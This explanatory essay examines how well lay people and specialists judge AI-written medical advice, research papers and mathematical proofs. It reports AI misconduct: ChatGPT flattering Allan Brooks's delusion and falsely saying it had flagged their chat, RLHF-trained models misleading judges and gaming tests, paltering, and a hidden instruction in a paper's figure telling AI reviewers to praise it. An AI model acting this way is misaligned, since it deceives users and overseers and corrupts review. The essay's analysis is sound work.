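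The experiment probably exaggerates how much people overrate chatbots in daily life. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50 to 63 per cent right. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o, were also older. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, but that doesn't tell us whether lay people would find the remaining mistakes easier to see. No specialists took part, so the results can't show how much knowledge of the subject would have helped.

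For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors online and had GPT-3, an early model, answer them too. Four physicians classed 56 per cent of the model's answers as highly accurate and 44 per cent as less accurate. Three groups of about 100 lay people then judged a selection of the answers.

The first group tried to tell which answers came from doctors and was right about half the time, no better than guessing. Their confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. The second group judged whether each answer was valid without knowing its source.

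| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness, out of 5 | Ease of understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.97 |
| AI, highly accurate | 95% | 4.26 | 4.58 |
| AI, less accurate | 87% | 4.06 | 4.48 |

Lay readers trusted the less accurate AI answers at least as much as the doctors' answers. They also found the AI answers easier to understand, which may partly explain their trust, since Scharrer's readers were also more readily convinced by articles that were easy to understand. Some of the doctors' replies were hasty and full of typing errors.

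However, the physicians' labels are a shaky standard. An answer could count as less accurate because three of the four physicians had said "maybe". The physicians also seem to have known that they were rating a machine. When Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to rate the answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the model and the doctors. Physicians who knew the source rated the model lower. So the specialists who judged blind agreed with the lay readers that the model was about as good as the doctors. The study is better evidence that lay people can't recognise AI text than that they are much worse than physicians at judging it.

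In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found that lay people did considerably better. Their 115 participants, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, read 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and a child's fever. On average, 75 per cent agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, and only 23 per cent agreed that the inaccurate advice was. The figure for inaccurate advice ranged from 11 per cent for heartburn to 36 per cent for a headache with disturbed vision.

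Most adults know something about heartburn, but few know the answers to professional examinations, so popular understanding may explain much of the difference between Denecke and Gabarron's results and Steyvers's. But Denecke and Gabarron had asked an AI system to write inaccurate advice on purpose, and such advice may be easier to spot than the mistakes a model makes when asked for a correct answer. Participants could also compare three versions of the advice for each complaint. The researchers, not clinicians, decided which advice was accurate.

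People who felt confident about understanding health information trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did. The chatbot's tone also made little difference, perhaps because its tentative answers expressed doubt less bluntly than the "I am not sure" in Steyvers's experiment. Even at the average rate, more than one person in five would have accepted bad advice about potentially dangerous symptoms.

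If knowledge helps, people with more medical training should find more errors in the same answers. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, had three doctors with one, four and 23 years of experience assess ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about drug treatment that hospital staff had sent to an advice centre in Hannover. The doctors compared each answer with the centre's reply without knowing which was which.

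All three doctors thought the centre's replies were better than ChatGPT's. The most experienced doctor found factual errors in 55.7 per cent of ChatGPT's answers, the least experienced in 45.7 per cent, and the one in between in 32.9 per cent. There was only one doctor at each level of experience, so these differences may reflect how strict each person was. The three also agreed poorly with one another, so nobody can say which of them counted the errors correctly.

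These doctors judged the AI's answers much more harshly than Shekar's lay readers did, but they were also comparing them with better ones. A senior physician approves every reply from the Hannover centre, while the doctors in Shekar's study had written a few quick lines on a website. To find out what training adds, researchers would have to give lay people and specialists the same answers, hide the source from both, and establish independently which answers are correct, and none of these studies did all three.

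### Research papers written by AI agents

A medical answer is easier to check than a research paper, which needs a good question and suitable evidence as well as correct facts. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents, models that can run programs and work through a long task, could produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. They chose two research papers that were not yet public and gave the central question of each to agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the characters that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble what a model expects.

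The agents had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus money for computing. They did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. An author of each original paper then graded the agents' version as a conference reviewer would, on a scale of 1 to 6. One version got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

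The reviewers mainly criticised the agents' judgement. The agents had tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them too early. In the paper on tables, the agent tested a few possible signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

A careful lay reader might catch that leap, because it is a mistake of ordinary logic, but she would find it harder to judge whether the data were good enough. She could also have noticed that the agents' papers cited fewer sources than the human versions (36 and 16, against 69 and 52) and that both ran over the conference's page limit. Both reviewers complained about the writing. If lay readers trust what they can follow, as Wang's did, they might have distrusted these papers, though mostly because of the prose.

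The agents had AI systems review their drafts, and these systems raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But they listed the fatal objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The human experts knew which objections mattered most. That judgment is close to what Collins thinks people learn through immersion, although the experts had also spent months on the question they were grading, which few members of their field had done.

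Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The physicians in Shekar's study marked AI answers down when they knew the source, so the reviewers' scores could be a little harsh. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions, but stronger models have appeared since.

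Specialists have passed AI-written papers in blind review. Kirgis and colleagues mention one that scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025, and another, prepared with some human help, that its developer says a major language-research conference accepted. They point out that many conference reviewers are inexperienced or work on other topics. When the conference they used as their standard had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. Passing peer review therefore doesn't show that anyone who understood the question examined an AI-written paper closely.

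No lay people read the agents' papers, so the study can't show how their judgments would have compared with the authors'. It does show that specialists can reject a paper outright even when it has competent experiments, working code and a plausible list of references.

### Allan Brooks and the mathematical discovery

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter near Toronto with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics in conversation with ChatGPT. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reports that the conversation lasted 300 hours over 21 days, and that he thought his formula could take down the internet and power a levitation beam.

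Brooks began by asking a chatbot an innocent question about mathematics. Futurism reports that he had already used it for recipes and financial advice, so he had some experience of it being useful. That experience gave him very little basis for judging whether it could assess a new mathematical theory. He could soon tell whether a recipe worked, but he had no training to test a proof.

He had doubts and asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and each time it reassured him. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (Hill and Freedman, 2025) describes how his work, health and family life suffered. He came to think he was under surveillance, and he contacted cybersecurity agencies to warn them.

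By Goldman's reasoning, ChatGPT's 50 reassurances were no evidence for the theory if it would have given them whether or not the theory was sound. Brooks was sensible to ask for a check, but he kept asking ChatGPT, the source he needed to check.

The chatbot is a different danger from Brink's manuscript because it can answer its reader. Brooks could put each new doubt to ChatGPT and get a reply that addressed it, so ChatGPT did very well on Anderson's test of whether a speaker answers criticism. Yet some of its replies were false in ways that had nothing to do with mathematics. Nolan (2025) reports in *Fortune*'s Chinese edition that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, studied the transcript and found that the chatbot had repeatedly told Brooks it had flagged their conversation to the company, when it had not.

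The length of the conversation may have made things worse. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025) reports that Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's model Claude, said that in long conversations chatbots can have trouble recognising that they have started saying absurd things and correcting course.

Brooks escaped the delusion by consulting Gemini, Google's chatbot, which had not been involved in those 300 hours. He then confronted ChatGPT, which admitted that none of it was real. His story helped at least one other person, a man called James. According to Michigan Public (2026), James still believed he had to rescue his own chatbot when he read about Brooks in the *New York Times* and recognised himself.

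Brooks could have protected himself earlier without learning any mathematics. A formula that could break the internet would be one of the most important discoveries in history, and mathematicians would rush to examine it, so he could have asked one to look. He could also have asked for a small demonstration that anybody could check, like Goldman's eclipse.

One case can't show how often this happens, and newspapers pick the most dramatic ones. This case also involves more than poor judgement of a technical text. Brooks is suing OpenAI, and *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports his claim that its product caused him to spiral into delusion. Flattery and exhaustion may have mattered as much as his ignorance of mathematics.

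### A second AI that disagrees

Brooks escaped when a second chatbot contradicted the first, and researchers have tested a more structured version of this. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), lay people, some with mainstream views on the pandemic and others sceptical, judged factual claims about Covid-19 before and after hearing from AI. They heard either two AI debaters arguing opposite sides or a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, which was right half the time.

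The debate raised accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while the single adviser lowered it by 1.3 per cent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reported similar results. Debate corrected far more beliefs than it reversed, while a single adviser increased people's confidence but not their accuracy.

Two AI debaters of similar ability may avoid Goldman's worry about practised debaters, because neither has an advantage. But a single adviser that is wrong half the time is a harsher test than a good chatbot would be. Ordinary users usually ask one model one question, so they are in the same position as the people who gained only confidence.

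### Ratings by people who can't check the answer

Lay people's mistakes in judging AI text can also affect what models write in future. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second program to predict those preferences, then adjust the model to produce answers that the program scores highly. If raters can't tell whether a convincing answer is correct, the training can reward convincing answers that are wrong.

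Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had taught language models to mislead people. They trained small models on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The 35 people who judged these arguments were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. In the second, a model wrote short programs, and ten students of computer science or electronics judged them.

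The training used two versions of the reward for the reading task. One came from general preferences between chatbots, and the other from ratings of answers and arguments like those in the experiment.

| Task | Rise in judges' approval | Judges' error rate before training | Judges' error rate after training | Rise in wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 points |
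| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 points |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 points |

The models' answers hardly became more correct, but judges approved of them more often. With the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time when choosing between two answers, which is worse than chance. The trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote code that passed the few simple tests the students tended to try, but failed harder ones.

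The judges' lack of expertise only partly explains their failure. They had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), far too little time to read one in full. The programming students knew the subject and had ten minutes, but they also got worse. Wen and colleagues did not include a comparison group of specialists with unlimited time.

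A more serious problem is that the training may have been faulty. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they consider major bugs, which made the set-up unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, the effect disappeared. However, they did not repeat the tests on people, and they describe their evidence as "not comprehensive". People in Wen's study did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but it is now doubtful whether ordinary training would have produced models that misled them so well.

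*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some separate evidence that training on human feedback can make text more misleading. It measured how often people made poor decisions after using an AI assistant in a marketplace. Paltering, or misleading people with true but selective statements, did the most harm after training, nearly twice as much as before. Vague, evasive wording became less misleading, and empty rhetoric did about as much harm as before.

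Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is especially hard for a non-specialist to detect because every statement she checks turns out to be correct. Much of Brink's case against AZT was misleading in the same way, whether or not he intended it. A rater who didn't know about the trials in pregnancy could have checked his references and still preferred his account.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident answer with a small mistake over an accurate one that admits uncertainty, and that training then makes models more assertive. The paper reports no new experiment, but its argument fits Steyvers's finding that people lose confidence in an answer when it opens by expressing doubt. If raters mark such answers down, they penalise the one feature that helped Steyvers's participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

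*Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) describes training models on people's opinions about which statements need a citation. This could make answers easier to check if the citations are good. But if users like irrelevant citations nearly as much as relevant ones, as *Search Arena* found, training on users' overall preferences could produce text that only looks well supported.

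*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* suggests that developers might help raters by showing them two opposing AI arguments, although weaker AI models gave mixed results as judges, and some became less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of using debate to reward a stronger model, at least on questions with verifiable answers.

Non-specialists can hire specialists, but this is expensive and doesn't settle every question. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for programs that score answers about images and text, offered experts $250 an hour and had three of them judge each answer. At first, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct in 61 per cent of cases, and better instructions raised this only to 75 per cent.

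Specialists sometimes disagree about what a good answer is. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health specialists who rated AI responses for safety disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, and argues that averaging their scores can't resolve the disagreement. A developer who replaces lay raters with specialists still has to decide which specialists to hire, much as the judges in the Bendectin cases had to decide which sciences to hear evidence from.

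## Whether an AI model can tell an outsider which papers a field trusts

A person who can't judge a technical claim could ask an AI model what specialists think of it. In 2017 Collins and colleagues imagined that citizens might one day use software like arXiv's filters to separate credible papers from the rest. Those filters measured only word choice. A language model has processed many of the reviews, replies and retraction notices in which scientists judge one another's work. Whether it can pass those judgements on to an outsider depends partly on how many of them scientists write down.

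### Conversation and print

Collins thinks scientists write down too few of their judgments about which papers to trust. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that professional scientists have to know what not to read, and that they learn this through long face-to-face contact with other experts. A language model has had no such contact. It can repeat what physicists have published, but it had no access to the conversations in which they stopped taking Joseph Weber seriously.

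However, Collins has written about those conversations and explicitly reported the field's verdict on Weber. Weber's 1996 paper would be a poor test of a model today, because the model could get the right answer from what Collins wrote. A fair test would need papers that insiders ignore and nobody has written about.

Scientists also record many judgements without a sociologist's help, as the medical literature on AZT shows. Some criticism that might once have been voiced only at a conference now appears online. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a 2026 survey about generative AI and people's confidence at work. Soon after the survey came out, Sandra Grinschgl, a researcher at the University of Bern, questioned its data on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers. The journal later retracted the survey because the author would not share the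 data.

A catalogue can record what researchers in a field think of a paper. The historian and sociologist Roth (2026) describes an index of physics papers that a German laboratory began in 1963. The physicists who compiled it gave mainstream papers more keywords, which made those papers easier to find. Today, readers who know the reputation of arXiv's "general physics" label can infer that a paper with that label probably interests no specialist group. But the label is a rough guide. In the 1960s, the library at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, admitted that its decisions to exclude borderline papers were "inevitably somewhat arbitrary".

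A model can sometimes search such scattered material better than a specialist. In October 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom had listed as open on his website. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom had missed them. But Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved problems nobody had solved for decades. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Although GPT-5 had found the right papers, Weil misunderstood their standing until Bloom, an insider, corrected him.

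The amount that a model could gather probably varies a great deal between fields, as the AZT and Weber cases suggest.

### Questions about gravitational waves

Collins wrote two questions that required some feel for how gravitational-wave detectors work, and he and his co-authors put them to several models. The first was whether an instrument like LIGO could detect a "breathing" wave, which would stretch and squeeze space equally in every direction perpendicular to its path. LIGO compares the lengths of two arms, so a breathing wave from directly overhead would change both equally and leave no difference to measure. Most of the models only described how such detectors work. Some answered that LIGO could not detect the wave. Others made odd suggestions, apparently unaware that nobody can turn the instrument or know beforehand when or from where a wave will arrive.

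The second prompt stated that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked the models to write up the finding for a physics journal. Only one or two models pointed out that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none that the waves from such a heavy black hole would have too low a frequency for LIGO to detect.

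The mistakes in these poor answers are about physics and instruments, not about which papers physicists trust. The limit on a neutron star's mass is in textbooks, so the models had probably processed it but failed to apply it. In the second prompt, Collins also asked for an article, not a check. A model might have done better if he had asked whether the detection was possible.

Collins and colleagues then tried eleven basic questions, six about gravitational waves and five about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists can measure it but can't yet explain its value. The researchers compared the ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 with two versions of it, one for each subject, that they had told to rely on ten fringe papers from viXra. Two physicists marked every answer out of ten.

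| Question | ChatGPT 5.1 | Marks | Version relying on fringe papers | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do gravitational waves exist? | Yes, as ripples in space-time | 7 and 9 | Yes, but not as ripples in space-time | 1 and 0 |
| Has LIGO detected them? | Yes | 8 and 7 | It has detected real signals, but not curvature of space-time | 2 and 2 |
| Can a mathematical formula express the fine-structure constant? | No valid formula exists | 7 and 8 | Yes, in several ways | 0 and 0 |

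Across the eleven questions, ChatGPT 5.1's marks ranged from 6 to 10 and averaged about 7.9. The fringe versions got between 0 and 2. The physicists wrote the questions and chose the fringe papers, so they could hardly have marked blind, but strict marking is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The fringe versions' low marks show mainly that a model will follow the sources someone tells it to trust. A student given the same ten papers and instruction would also have got the physics wrong, much as Mbeki's view of AZT depended on Brink's selection of papers. The danger is that a user might not know about the instruction. Collins and colleagues see no reason to think anyone would come across these versions at present.

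The researchers tested no lay readers. They expect non-specialists to find the fringe answers convincing, and say that those among them who weren't physicists could not have spotted the difference without help. This is plausible, since lay people in other experiments often failed to spot a model's mistakes. But some of the answers should have been easy to catch. Anyone who had memorised the beer-mat sentence that gravitational waves are ripples in space-time could have noticed that the fringe version contradicted it.

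The ordinary model, ChatGPT 5.1, dismissed a supposed link between the fine-structure constant and the golden ratio as coincidence and sided with mainstream science throughout. Collins and colleagues explain that mainstream writing dominates the internet in technical subjects, so a model that generates likely answers will usually generate mainstream ones. They warn that a change in the balance of online discussion could change those answers even if nobody tampered with the model.

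The experiment can't show whether they are right about the cause, because on these questions most of the writing presumably agrees with the specialists. To find out, researchers would have to ask about a subject where most of the accessible writing contradicts the specialists, as can happen in the data voids that mislead people who search online. They would also have to include disputed papers, because all eleven questions were about well-established physics, which a good newspaper would also have got right.

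### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. A model that can learn from text which papers are credible should therefore be able to identify retracted ones, especially famous ones. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested this on three models with 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all the papers before October 2023, and the models' training data ran to at least mid-2024. He gave the models each paper's title and abstract, without internet access, and asked whether a journal had retracted it.

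| Model | Developer | Retracted papers recognised, out of 161 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | OpenAI | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | DeepSeek | 19 (12%) |

All three models identified the same 14 papers as retracted. Random guessing would have produced an overlap of one at most, so their training data must have contained something about those cases. But they all missed 125 of the papers, and even when they identified a retraction, they usually got the details wrong. When they denied one, they often gave the reason that the title and abstract didn't mention it, which is a bad reason because the abstract was written before the retraction.

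The models very rarely made the opposite mistake. Given the titles and abstracts of ordinary articles, they wrongly reported only 28 retractions in about 48,800 usable answers. A "yes" from one of these models is therefore worth following up, but a "no" is only weak evidence that a paper has not been retracted. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a journal has retracted a paper. GPT OSS answers "no" for 82 per cent of retracted papers and for nearly all sound ones, so its "no" should lower her estimate only to a little over 8 per cent.

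Thelwall also asked the models whether articles contained clear errors of method. They answered "yes" for most of the articles in all eight journals he used, and Gemma answered "yes" for at least 97 per cent of the articles in each journal. When Thelwall checked some of the reported errors by hand, many were wrong or trivial. A model that reports clear errors in almost every paper can't help a reader choose between them.

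Thelwall's new study did not use the strongest models of 2026. He notes that models with web access can look a paper up, but he didn't test how often they do. An earlier study by Thelwall and others, in 2025, suggested that models might never take a retraction into account when they answer questions about an article. But the models in the new study nearly always identified a paper as retracted when its title began with the word "RETRACTED". An outsider should therefore check the journal's current page for the paper, or Google Scholar, which by 2015 marked Wakefield's paper as retracted.

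A retraction is much easier to find than evidence that physicists ignored Weber. If offline models miss most famous retractions, they will probably do worse with papers that specialists have merely stopped reading.

### What an outsider can check

People usually ask a model whether a claim is true or what a paper found. They should also ask whether specialists accept it, which reviews cover it, who has criticised it, and whether the journal has corrected it. In 2024, for instance, *Science* published a study which found that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20 per cent on average. The study later won a prize from the journal's publisher. A good answer about the study's standing would add that *Science* has since issued an expression of concern, a formal warning, because the authors found inconsistencies in their data. They say a new analysis supports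 their findings.

An AI model can tell an outsider whether a field trusts a paper only if other researchers have had time to respond to it. In October 2026 Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about a proof that OpenAI had released days earlier. She writes in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that its answer called the result "a serious hallucination". Specialists had hardly begun to check the proof, so there was very little expert opinion for the model to draw on. Its answer was probably a judgement of the argument itself, and Lee's readers had no easy way to check that judgement.

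Giving a model the paper and asking for an opinion can also be risky. Retraction Watch reports that Nick Brown, who investigates errors in research, found an instruction for any AI reviewer to give a paper a good review, hidden in a tiny, camouflaged font inside a figure. A biomechanics journal published the paper and has now retracted it. Because of tricks like this, an outsider should put more weight on what other scientists have published about a paper than on a model's review of it.

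She should then check the sources, beginning with whether they exist. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. A fake reference is a good reason to distrust a text, and she can spot one without knowing any science. It proves much less if the references are all real, since the great majority of papers still pass that test.

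If the decision matters, an outsider should ask a specialist. Weil could have learned what "open" meant by sending Bloom one message. But specialists have limited time, and AI can produce claims much faster than specialists can examine them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, and that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, said that just going through the list of abstracts was overwhelming.

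Mathematics has a check that medicine lacks. A person or a model can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The Lean program checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry", so a complete proof must contain no "sorry" and no extra axioms. Somebody who knows no mathematics could run the check, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's reputation.

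About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the checked manuscripts first.

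A Lean check can still mislead somebody who doesn't know what it covers. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original equals 1 and the factorised version equals −1. When they asked the model to put the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. A user who knew only that Lean had accepted the model's version might think her own proof was sound.

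They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's best-known proof. In September 2026 the company had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It published a paper together with Lean code. One estimate in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives of a function, while the matching estimate in the code requires five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

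Anders Hansen, one of the three, still thinks the code contains a correct solution. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models might have found two distinct proofs. An outsider who wants to know only whether the problem has a solution can therefore rely on the code, as long as it states the problem correctly. A mathematician who wants to use an argument from the written paper has to check that argument separately.

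Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical writing faithfully is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can do that for every program. But this limit applies to a method meant to work on every possible text. A specialist can still compare one paper with its code, and a model can help. GPT-6 Astra found the mismatch over derivatives in less than four minutes, though the researchers had told it which part of the paper worried them.

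A correct formal proof may also prove something other than what its publisher announced. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics. Proving existence is part of another Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar reward. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who later released the Lean code.

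Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code establishes only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem excludes this form unless a proof also establishes further properties. Woit is openly hostile to OpenAI's publicity and complains that the press has presented the committee as affirming a major result. But if he is right about the code, every line of it could be correct and the announcement would still be misleading. An outsider could find the exclusion in the official description but would need a specialist to tell her whether it applies to this proof.

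Specialists have found some of the manuscripts very hard to read. Lee's colleague looked at the paper on one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the papers if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, was more positive about the papers he looked at and thought they cited other people's work better.

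AI-written papers pose a problem for Collins's account of expertise. Mathematicians learned to ignore badly written papers from strangers because such papers were usually wrong, but a model can write an unreadable paper that contains a correct proof. Checking the proof in Lean could then correct the mathematicians' first impression as well as help outsiders.

The check can't show whether a result matters. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University thought a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would have earned a human an "instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Other questions were so specialised that several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them.

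A proof's usefulness doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it either. In late November a number theorist, named as Dongryul Kim in 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), said that one of the October proofs had simplified his work. The proof was still unchecked, and he didn't know whether anybody understood it.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, went through 30 of the manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven notable, and that just one had a Lean proof. An outsider could have confirmed that proof by running it in Lean, but she would have needed somebody like Buzzard to pick out the seven.
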